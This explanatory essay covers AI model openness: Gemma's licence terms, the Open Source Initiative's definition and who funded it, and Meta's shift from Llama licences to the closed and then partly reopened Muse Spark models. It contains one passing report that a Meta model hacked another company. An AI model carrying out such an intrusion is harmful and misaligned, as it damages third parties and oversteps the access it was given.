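Google's main language model, Gemini, is closed. In February 2024 the company released the weights of two much smaller models, called Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

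Google called Gemma "open" but not open source. It explained that open models offer free access to the weights while the terms of use vary, as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Google Puts Advanced Gemini AI Tech into 'Open Model' Gemma* (2024). RedMonk's analysts praised this as proof that a company can get full credit for sharing a model without misusing the term "open source". Fortune (2024) pointed out that Google, unlike Meta with Llama 2, also placed no special limits on large competitors.

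The terms were still restrictive. Willison (2024) objected to a clause that required users to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version of Gemma, since one of the main reasons to run your own model is that nobody else can change it. Google has since removed that clause, but its *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covers the models before Gemma 4, keeps several other restrictions.

A software firm that adapts one of those older models to sort letters for medical clinics must include Google's list of prohibited uses in its contract with every clinic. If the firm breaks any of the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the firm must then delete every copy it controls. Google also reserves the right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise", although it has no obvious way to reach a file on a clinic's own computer. A licence can therefore make it illegal to keep using weights even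 when the developer can't take them back.

On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI had used for gpt-oss eight months earlier. The firm could now adapt the model for almost any lawful purpose if it kept the licence notices and marked the files it changed. Google could not withdraw that permission simply because it disliked how a clinic used the model. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) promised developers that they would no longer need to navigate "prescriptive terms of service", but did not mention that those terms were Google's own.

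The licence is open source, but Google, like OpenAI with gpt-oss, has not published the training data. Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* still calls the family "open-weight", which is more accurate than some coverage that described the change as a move from open weights to open source.

By adopting the new licence, Google gave up its contractual ban on harmful uses, probably with little loss of safety. In return, cautious companies could adopt the model without asking their lawyers to study an unfamiliar contract. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that downloads of all Gemma models had risen from over 400 million in April to more than a billion in August. The licence may have had little to do with that increase.

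Google acknowledged that it benefits from open technology, which it described as "good for our company, good for our users, and good for our world". Like OpenAI, it gives away smaller models and charges for its best ones. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, and Google sells access to Gemini.

### Do all three companies follow the money?

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). The report was for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and came out on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

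Lévesque describes each company's legal structure, compares it with the company's conduct, and looks for ways outsiders could enforce the missions. The three companies make similar promises but have very different structures, and OpenAI's has changed. If structure mattered much, she should find that the companies behave differently, or that OpenAI's conduct changed when its structure did.

She finds instead that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of AI. Companies must keep raising money to train and run their models, so a mission that puts off investors threatens the company. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the report, Lévesque predicted that stock market listings would weaken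 the missions further, but would also give activists new tools as shareholders and through securities disclosure rules.

Much of the record supports her. Google refused to give DeepMind independence, and OpenAI reversed its dismissal of Altman. All three companies also keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models.

One clear failure would be enough to show that an unusual structure does not guarantee good conduct, but three companies are too few to show that structure makes no difference. Anthropic and Google also differ in their founders, staff, customers and wealth, and any of these differences could hide or mimic the effect of a trust. Google fits Lévesque's explanation badly because it has paid for DeepMind largely from advertising profits and has needed outside investors much less than the other two companies. If commercial interests still drive its decisions,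 the need to raise capital can't be the whole reason.

Deciding what counts as a tension is also hard. Restricting Mythos lost Anthropic sales but also suited it commercially, so one researcher could count the restriction as a sacrifice for the mission and another as good business. Many release decisions are similarly ambiguous, so the result of a comparison of only three companies can depend on how the researcher classifies a few decisions.

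"Any tensions" is a strong claim, and some evidence contradicts it:

- Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, and sued when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*.
- OpenAI apparently accepted both of its safety committee's formal requests for a delay.
- Google DeepMind let commercial users have AlphaFold 2 for free, after Alphabet had already set up a drug company. In December 2026 it also released CellGemma, an open model that predicts how cells respond to drugs, as Razzaq (2026), in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, reported.

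Anthropic's refusal is the best of these examples because the company risked losing government business, and because its conduct can be compared fairly directly with Google's. Both companies had set limits on weapons and surveillance. Google deleted its limits without any known order to do so, while Anthropic kept its own under heavy pressure. This counts against the claim that all three always choose money. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's structure made the difference, since the same founders might have refused while running an ordinary corporation. Google's AlphaFold 2 release shows that a company doesn't need a special legal form to give away something valuable, although Google also gained a lot of prestige from it.

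Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, two Harvard scholars, worry about the opposite problem. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they object that OpenAI and Anthropic take money from profit-seeking investors, then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice. The only earlier case they know of is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, where they argue the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

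If Lévesque is right that financial interest always wins, investors have little to fear from these guardians. Her view is easier to reconcile with Fried and Reiter's if she is describing what the guardians have done so far and they are describing what the guardians have the power to do. Alphabet's investors don't face a risk from such guardians, because DeepMind's managers never got the independent structure they wanted. Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's because a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. By September, Anthropic's certificate no longer included that power.

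## The Open Source AI Definition: who wrote it, who paid and what it requires

Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss both have open source licences, but neither is open source AI under the definition that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published on 28 October 2024. OSI, the charity that maintains the definition of open source software, decided to define open source AI partly because companies were calling models open source while their licences restricted what people could do with them. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* calls this practice "openwashing". No AI developer wrote the definition, but several large ones helped fund OSI, and some of their employees took part in the drafting.

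### Writing to a deadline

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work on the definition in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions. The main difficulty was that nobody could say what takes the place of source code in a trained model. In early 2023 OSI proposed to its partners a drafting process that would end in 2025. OSI says they all thought this was too slow, because companies were already misusing the term and European regulators might write their own definition first. The board set a deadline of October 2024 and required examples of real AI systems that met the definition, so OSI could not adopt one that no existing system met.

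OSI hired a consulting firm, Do Big Good, to run the process, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for outreach to people such projects usually leave out. More than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries took part. Thirty-two of them formed four groups in February 2024 to study four systems their makers described as open: Meta's Llama 2, the language models BLOOM and Pythia, and OpenCV, a computer vision library. Two of the eight people in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta. The BLOOM group included one Google employee, and the Pythia group included one from Microsoft. The others came mostly from universities, nonprofits, public bodies and other companies.

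### How OSI counted the votes

Each group voted on which parts of a system people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. OSI took the list of parts from the Linux Foundation. It then compared each part's votes with μ, the average number of votes per part, as it explains in *Why Artificial Intelligence needs to be Open Source?*

| Votes for a part | If the average is 20 | OSI's label | Example |
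|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2μ | More than 40 | Required | Weights, training code |
| 1.5μ to 2μ | 30 to 40 | Likely required | Code for preparing the data |
| μ to 1.5μ | 20 to 30 | Maybe required | Training data |
| 0.5μ to μ | 10 to 20 | Likely not required | Model card (a short description of the model) |
| Less than 0.5μ | Less than 10 | Not required | None |

OSI kept the parts in the top two rows and left out the rest, including the training data. It admits it drew this line arbitrarily. It wanted to see whether a definition that did not require the data would still exclude models like Llama.

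Under this way of counting, a part's label depends on how its votes compared with the average for all parts, not on whether most voters wanted it. If every member had voted for every part, each would have received exactly the average, and all of them, even the weights, would have been labelled "maybe required". The label for the training data therefore doesn't show how many members wanted it.

Only the Llama 2 group could also cast votes of −1. A post on OSI's forum, *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, accuses OSI of letting Meta's employees cancel other people's votes to keep training data out of the requirements. Sam, who contributes to the volunteer AI laboratory Kwaai, writes in *The Missing Third Leg* that without the negative votes the count favoured requiring the data. OSI calls the −1 option an oversight and says that, after the complaint, it recounted without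 the negative votes and got the same result. The votes are on a public spreadsheet, so the two sides may disagree about the cutoff for requiring a component rather than about the arithmetic.

According to Sam, OSI also told a public meeting that the results of the vote were never meant to be scientific, representative or democratic. That seems a fair description of a poll of 32 volunteers. But OSI still cites the groups' views in its FAQ as a reason for leaving the data out.

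Volunteers then tried the draft on 13 systems. Most volunteers could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents online. As a result, OSI decided to keep approving licences but not to certify AI systems. A company can therefore announce that its model meets the definition, and if OSI disagrees, it can do little more than say so publicly.

### What a developer must provide

Version 1.0 requires three things, and the requirements are the same whether a company calls its product an open source system, an open source model or open source weights:

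- the weights, under terms that OSI approves;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, under an open source licence;
- "data information", which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

Suppose a hospital trains a model on public web pages, a medical archive it bought, and its own patients' records. It must say where to find the web pages and where to buy the archive. It can keep the records private, but it must describe what they contain and how it collected, selected, labelled and filtered them. Another hospital could then assemble similar records from its own patients and train a comparable model.

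The Open Source Initiative made this clause stricter during drafting. Version 0.0.8, from May 2024, listed the details about the data only as examples of what a developer might disclose. The final text uses the words "must include" and requires a complete description of all the data.

According to OSI's explanation of the definition, a developer must share any training data that it may legally pass on. But the definition itself requires only a description of the data and a list of places to get it, so a developer who wanted to do the minimum would follow the definition.

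The test gives different results for three well-known models:

| Model | Weights | Code and data information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, from the institute AI2 | Free for any use | Complete, with the full training data | Passes |
| BLOOM, from the research project BigScience | The licence forbids some uses | Enough to pass | Fails on the licence alone |
| gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI | Free for almost any use | OpenAI published neither the training code nor the data | Fails |

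BLOOM and gpt-oss both fail the Open Source AI Definition, although a researcher can learn much more about how BLOOM came to behave as it does. BLOOM fails because its makers tried to prevent harmful uses, and the first freedom OSI requires is use for any purpose. Four models passed in 2024: Pythia, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the research group LLM360, which reviewed its own models. Llama 2 failed because of both its licence and what Meta did not release.

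### Can people study a model without its data?

Many free-software advocates think OSI gave up too much. FOSS Force reported that Bruce Perens, who wrote the original software definition, called the AI definition "less than open source". FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that a year later neither he nor Amanda Brock, who runs the trade body OpenUK, had changed their minds.

Sam's example is Whisper, OpenAI's model for transcribing speech. OpenAI published the weights and code under an open source licence but not the recordings it used for training. People can use and share Whisper, but they can do little to change it except fine-tune it.

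An academic who replied to Sam made the argument more precise with the example of a researcher who has an idea for improving Whisper. She builds her idea into a new version and trains it on her own recordings, because she can't get OpenAI's. If the new version makes fewer mistakes, she can't tell whether her idea helped or her recordings were better. With OpenAI's recordings, she could test her idea without also changing the data.

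OSI replies that a model's training data is not equivalent to a program's source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the data. This is true of fine-tuning but not of the researcher's experiment. OSI's own *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) praises a study that supports its critics' case. Researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it, which required the full dataset. A developer with a good reason to withhold its data could pass OSI's test, but outside researchers couldn't run that study on its model.

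OSI has a better legal argument for not requiring developers to release training data. A hospital can't publish its patients' records. OSI also points out in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that copyright differs between countries. The Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia, appears to be legal to share in Japan, faces a legal challenge in the United States and has an unclear status in the European Union. If the definition required the data, Pythia might be open source in Japan but not in the United States. Developers can also train models on data that never leaves its owners' devices, so they have no dataset to publish.

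Mozilla describes another case where publishing training data would do harm. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves control of the recordings with the communities that gave them. If the definition required developers to publish their training data, the broadcaster's models would not qualify as open source unless those communities gave up that control.

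These are good reasons for an exception, but the exception is wide. OSI accepts copyright as a reason not to share data, so a company that trained its model on millions of copyrighted books could describe the books without publishing any of them.

OSI also warns that a full data requirement would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on open data. That is a fair answer to people who want openly licensed data, but Sam would accept any data that outsiders can get, even if they may not pass it on. He would be satisfied with a model that another forum member described, which was trained on satellite images that anyone can download free from a government server but that the developer has no right to redistribute. The remaining disagreement is about data that outsiders can't get at all.

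Sam suggested giving those models a separate label, such as "Open Source AI Lite". That seems a sensible compromise because the hospital could still publish its model and users would know what was missing. OSI prefers a single baseline that other organisations can add stricter rules to.

### Is the bar too high for companies?

Meta rejected the Open Source AI Definition. Its spokesperson said there is "no single open-source AI definition", because earlier ones do not cover the complexity of current models, according to GZERO Media's *What is open source AI anyway*. Meta also said that the restrictions in Llama's licence help keep people safe, and that it was cautious about disclosing its training data while the law was changing.

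Meta is right that nobody owns the term, but the definition's requirements can be met, since Google's T5 meets them. Some coverage made them sound stricter than they are. Gizmodo's *What Does Open-Source AI Actually Mean?*, for example, told readers that a developer must make the training data itself freely available.

The main obstacle is probably that publishing a full account of its data helps a company's competitors and gives copyright holders a list of works to sue over. One supporter of the definition, quoted by BigDATAwire (2024), warned that an "ideologically pristine" standard that no developer met could backfire. That is a reasonable argument against requiring the data itself, but a weaker one against requiring a description, which a developer can write with little difficulty unless it has something to hide or protect.

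The definition may have changed what some companies call their models. Euronews (2024) reported that, according to OSI's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, Microsoft and Google had stopped using "open source" for models that were not fully open, but talks with Meta had failed. Consistent with this, Google calls Gemma "open" or "open-weight", though it changed the label without changing what it publishes.

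### Who paid

OSI is far smaller than the companies whose claims it judges. These figures come from its report for 2024, *A year of tremendous progress*, and its *2025 annual report*.

| Year | Total revenue | From sponsors | From grants | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $776,000 | $353,000 | None | $90,000 surplus |
| 2024 | $1,091,000 | $520,000 | $249,000 | $56,000 surplus |
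| 2025 | $667,000 | $357,000 | $50,000 | $462,000 deficit |

Sponsors supplied about half of OSI's revenue in the year it finished the definition. *OSI Sponsor 2024* (2024) lists prices from $3,000 to $50,000 for sponsoring the drafting itself. Those sponsors got logos, publicity and speaking slots, but no vote on the text. Sponsors at the highest level could speak at every meeting. General sponsorship of OSI cost from $5,000 to more than $100,000.

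Google, Meta and Microsoft have all sponsored OSI, but its accounts do not show how much each gave. In *10 Years Of Open Source Funding*, O'Brien used archived web pages and price lists to estimate that all sponsors together gave about $3.1 million between 2014 and 2023. Google is first in his list of the top ten, Facebook (now Meta) fourth, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub fifth and Microsoft itself eighth. Amazon is not in the top ten, although OSI names it among the employers of people who took part in the drafting. In its *Members Newsletter* of July 2024, three months before it published the definition, OSI thanked Microsoft and other companies for joining or renewing.

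These sums are negligible for Google, but a single sponsor paying $100,000 would have provided nearly a fifth of OSI's sponsorship money in 2024.

### Did the money change the text?

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks OSI was "co-opted by industry players" that want to keep secrets and still use the open source label, FOSS Force reported. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, argues that OSI's haste made it an easy target for capture, and notes that GitHub was the "Thought Leader" for OSI's first discussions of AI. The Conservancy would have preferred OSI to publish recommendations and wait before calling anything a definition.

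The sponsors do not appear to have gained a favourable definition from their funding. Meta's Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 both failed to meet it, and OSI made the data clause stricter in the last months, when it most needed the sponsors' goodwill. None of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon endorsed the definition at its launch, and some companies complained that the process had moved too quickly for them to agree an official position.

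Sponsorship then fell by 31% in 2025. OSI blames a general decline in technology sponsorship and a change of executive director. Some companies may also have been unhappy with the definition, but nobody has shown this.

OSI also has some formal protection from sponsors' influence. Members and affiliated organisations elect two thirds of its board, according to *OSI Sponsor 2026* (2026), and Maffulli (2025) says in *Open Source and AI* that the board does not act for sponsors. Directors could still worry about the budget.

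No sponsor is known to have changed a clause. The definition lets developers keep their data private, as the companies wanted, but OSI had its own reasons for allowing this, especially its board's demand that some existing models qualify. Requiring developers to release their data might have disqualified Pythia, which OSI openly said it wanted to include. If the companies had influence, it more likely came through their employees in the working groups than through sponsorship money.

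### What developers publish now

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, welcomed the definition in 2024 as an important step forward. In an August 2026 report, it reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. The review covered only the best-known releases. In the report's introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code.

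OSI asked only for a description of the data because it thought a stricter rule would leave too few models. Two years later, the leading developers had not supplied even that. This weakens both OSI's case for the looser rule and the critics' belief that OSI wrote the definition to suit those developers.

There is also little sign that the definition has led anyone to publish more. Volunteers did most of their reviews of the models that passed in May 2024, before OSI had finished the text, so the developers of those models had decided what to publish without it. Companies also lose few users by withholding data. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, which Mozilla defines as models with downloadable weights.

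OSI has little money to argue for its definition. It spent about $58,000 on its AI programme in 2025, roughly 9% of its total programme spending.

### Grades instead of a pass mark

Neither BLOOM nor gpt-oss meets OSI's definition, although BLOOM's makers published much more. Several organisations have tried to capture such differences by grading each part of a system separately.

OSI took its list of parts from the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has three classes. The lowest requires a developer to publish the weights and some documentation under open licences. The middle class also requires the code, and the highest requires the training data as well. A company can therefore claim the lowest class without releasing its code or training data.

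The European Open Source AI Index grew out of work by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, two researchers in the Netherlands. It marks 14 features of each model, including the data, code, documentation and licence, as open, partly open or closed. Readers can see what a company has left out, which makes openwashing easier to spot.

Mozilla announced its framework in August 2026 in *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. The framework came out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. It also considers each part of an AI system separately, but it gives no overall grade and deliberately names no correct level of openness. Mozilla adds that people cannot judge a model's safety from its weights alone, because the risk also depends on the safeguards around the model and where someone uses it.

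These schemes also suit companies that don't want to be told their models aren't open. If openness is a matter of degree, Meta can call Llama open and point to the parts it published. OpenForum Europe objected to gradients for this reason. The Linux Foundation's classes and the Dutch researchers' index partly avoid the problem, because a low class or a row of closed features is embarrassing. Mozilla's framework does the least to prevent it. Regulators still have to set a threshold when they decide whether a developer deserves an exemption.

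### Does openness loosen large companies' control?

David Gray Widder, who spoke on one of OSI's first podcasts about AI, has a more basic objection. He, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2023 that even a fully open model does little to weaken the largest technology companies. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and paid labour, which a licence doesn't supply and few other organisations can afford.

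They also argue that companies profit from openness. According to *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they and the economist Nick Srnicek say that by giving software away, companies can shape industry standards, benefit from other people's improvements and spread their own tools. The paper quotes a leaked Google memo, which warned that open source would outcompete Google and recommended that the company "own the ecosystem".

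Mozilla's figures give this argument some support. Developers most often named the cost of infrastructure and computing as an obstacle to using open models (27%). On a general index of ability, the best open model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

Defenders of openness reply that most people want to use a model, not train a leading one. Farmers in East Africa, for example, can photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Who owns the largest data centres matters little to them, since nobody can withdraw the model or raise its price.

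This is a good answer about small models, but it does not help anyone who wants to build a rival to GPT-6 or Claude. The Swiss consortium, which trained its model on public supercomputers, comes closer. Its example supports both sides. Openness let everyone else use the model, but the consortium could build it only because the public had already paid for the machines. Governments can fund that computing power, but a licence cannot provide it.

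## Meta: licences called open source, a closed flagship and a partial return

Meta made downloadable language models popular and for years called them open source. OSI disagrees, both because of the licences and because of what Meta leaves out of its releases. Meta replied in 2024 that no single definition of open source exists, but it has not offered a general one of its own. Outsiders have to infer what Meta means by the term from each model's licence and from the essays of Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive and controlling shareholder.

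### From a leaked research model to Llama 2

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. The terms ruled out commercial use, as SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* notes. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and programmers were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. That June, two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks.

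After its first LLaMA model leaked, Meta released the next one more widely. In July 2023 it offered Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses, and Zuckerberg called it open source. The leak may have made this decision easier, since people who wanted to misuse a Meta model already had one. But companies that respected its licence could not build products on the leaked model.

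### What the Llama licences restricted

Meta wrote a new licence for each main version of Llama and kept changing the terms.

| Version | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Using Llama's output to improve other models | Users based in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Need Meta's permission | Banned | Same rights as others |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Need Meta's permission | Banned | Same rights as others |
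| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Need Meta's permission | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Same rights as others |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | Need Meta's permission | Allowed, on the same condition | No rights to models that handle images |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Need Meta's permission | Allowed, on the same condition | No rights to models that handle images |

The rule on large companies affected very few firms, but they were Meta's main competitors. Fortune (2023) called it a move to lock out rivals and mentioned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Meta could refuse permission "in its sole discretion". A company's user count included its affiliates' users, so even a ten-person subsidiary of Google needed permission.

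Meta counts users only in the month before each release. A messaging company with 50 million users in June 2023 and 800 million in March 2025 could keep using Llama 2 without Meta's permission, but would need permission to use Llama 4.

The rule also let Meta charge distributors. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 that large cloud companies reselling Llama should give Meta part of the revenue.

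The ban on using Llama's output affected researchers and start-ups more. A university would have broken the Llama 2 licence if it had Llama write 10,000 practice questions and then trained another company's model on them. Meta dropped the ban in the *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* and asked instead for credit in the new model's name. In October 2024, three months later, Gizmodo still gave the ban as a reason why Llama was not open source.

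Llama 3.1's licence required the names of models built on it to begin with "Llama", but this rule was easy to ignore. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one such model as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Meta is not known to have objected.

Every version also came with an acceptable-use policy that banned crime, deception, military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. An electricity company's lawyers would probably stop its engineers from using Llama to run the grid, but the policy could not stop deliberate misuse. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised, and a few days later it gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

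The most severe restriction applied to the EU. The Llama 4 terms gave people living there and companies based there no rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. All the Llama 4 models that Meta released were multimodal, so a software firm in Berlin could not legally build on any of them, though its staff could use an American product that contained one. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. Whatever the reason, a licence that excludes companies based on their location is hard to call open source by any established definition.

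### Zuckerberg's two sets of reasons

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* with Llama 3.1. Intelligibberish's *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story* quotes a line describing open source AI as "the world's best shot" at using the technology for everyone's prosperity and security.

He argued mainly that open models would benefit the public by preventing a few companies from controlling AI. He said they would also let small firms and governments adapt a model and keep their data private. He thought open models would be safer because more people could inspect them and large institutions with plenty of computing power could hold off individual criminals. He doubted that closing American models would keep them from China, since spies could probably steal the weights anyway.

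He also acknowledged that Meta would benefit. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want Meta's AI products to depend on a competitor in the same way. If outsiders built tools around Llama, Meta could use them. Because Meta did not sell access to its models, giving them away cost it no revenue, while doing so would have hurt a company like OpenAI.

In 2024 both sets of reasons supported the same decision, so the decision is not evidence of which mattered more to Meta. They would conflict if Meta started selling access to its models or if developers stopped building on Llama, because the commercial reasons would weaken while the argument about concentrated power would not.

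Neither set was a promise, and Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel three months earlier that Meta would stop publishing models if their abilities changed so much that doing so would be irresponsible.

### Muse Spark stays on Meta's machines

Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Zuckerberg then hired Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer. The hire followed a deal reportedly worth $15 billion, according to Telecomlive. Wang leads a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

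In a July 2025 letter reported by Entrepreneur, Zuckerberg said he hoped everyone would have a superintelligent AI to help them. He added that this would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

The new group launched its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. People could use it through Meta's own apps, and a few selected partners could try it through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any customer can usually build on. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said "we hope to open-source future versions of the model" and gave no reason for keeping this one closed.

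Wang gave a reason later. He told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated twenty days after the launch, supports him. Meta's testers could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The model did much better than human experts at some tasks, such as working out why a laboratory experiment had failed. The testers therefore rated it "high risk", and Meta's safety framework allowed deployment only with safeguards that reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Some of those safeguards detect users who keep asking dangerous questions over a long period, which Meta can do only when the model runs on its own machines.

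Other results in the report make the danger look less unusual. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the practical obstacles to making and using such weapons.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

By this measure, anyone who wanted help with a biological weapon could already download a model at least as good as Muse Spark, so publishing it may have added little risk in biology, the area Wang emphasised. These scores may understate the risk, because Meta compared the models' general laboratory knowledge only with that of closed rivals. Even if the risk was small, Meta had better grounds for caution than OpenAI had with GPT-2.

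The testers did not try retraining Muse Spark to do harm, a test OpenAI had run on gpt-oss, because they assumed that users would not have the weights. The report therefore shows that a hosted Muse Spark was acceptable under Meta's rules, but not how dangerous an open one would have been. Wang, the executive in charge of building the model, shared responsibility for the key risk decisions with the director of alignment and risk.

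### The essay of August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a long essay, two weeks after a shorter article in the *Wall Street Journal*. *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, by Bloomberg's Griffin and Wagner, quotes his central objection to rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which is that it is "inherently problematic" to think AI so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could make it safe. He also wrote that because most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, institutions will gain power over individuals if those laboratories lead, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

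This repeats the public-benefit argument of 2024, which applied just as well in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Zuckerberg is also making it while controlling one of the largest companies in the world. The timing was awkward too, because a Meta model had hacked another company only days before the essay (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

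The same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no limits on large companies, Europeans or military users. Willison (2026) welcomed this in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* as a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". The licence is open source, but OSI's definition of open source AI requires more than an open source licence.

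Meta promised to release the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. It had launched that model with closed weights only five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Meta had probably planned the open release before the closed launch, since it seems unlikely that it changed its mind in five days.

### Which weights Meta published

Meta kept the promise on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. It released Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training, as Muse Spark Open.

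| Model | Launch | Weights | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Meta kept the original version closed | None |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Published in August | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Published in October as Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License |
| Muse Wonder | Autumn 2026 | Closed, and Meta wants to keep it that way | None |

By December 2026 Meta had done everything it promised in August, but its most advanced model was closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported from Bloomberg that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. "Performance" presumably refers to Meta's lead over competitors, or the lead it hopes to gain.

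Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) consistently calls the model "open-weight". Meta's wording has become more accurate since Llama 2, though its terms are in some ways stricter.

The Muse Model License lets developers adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software for free (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). They must show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and may not use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months.

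A supermarket chain with $5 billion in sales could therefore build Muse Spark Open into its stock-control software without paying, but a hosting company with $30 million in revenue would need Meta's agreement to sell access to the model. The Llama licences would have let that hosting company sell access without asking, and would have stopped only a very large company from doing so.

The hosting rule matters more because the model is so large. It has 816 billion parameters, and to run it on home computers Meta needed two of Apple's most powerful desktops, with about a terabyte of memory between them. Most people will therefore have to use a hosted copy. They can choose between several hosts, which is more choice than with a closed model, but Meta has some control over which large hosts can offer it and on what terms.

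### Why Meta closed, then partly reopened

Safety can explain why Meta closed Muse Spark in April, but not fully why it opened a later version in October. The later version was probably no less capable in biology, and extra safety training is weak protection for a model that anyone can retrain. Meta said that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in its safety framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and promised a full evaluation report later. Without that report, outsiders could not tell whether Meta had found better protection, decided that other open models already posed the same danger, or applied a different standard.

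Competition explains both decisions more easily. In April, Meta was trying to catch up after Llama 4, and publishing its first promising model would have helped rivals match it. By October it had Muse Wonder and could give away its second-best model with less risk. It could also lead a category that its American rivals had mostly left alone. Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, while the American open model Inkling scored 31.1. The best Chinese open models were still ahead in coding, and Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark Open by 85 to 76.4 on one test.

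Meta also presented the return as a contest with China. Wang wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States, but he expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and regards that as a good outcome. These views are compatible if his main concern is whose model everyone builds on, which was one of Zuckerberg's commercial reasons in 2024.

Patience sees the release as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware the company does not control. That view fits the fact that people can run Muse Glimmer on their own computers, and Meta's work with Apple to make both models run well on Macs. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had cited his frustration with Apple as a reason for openness.

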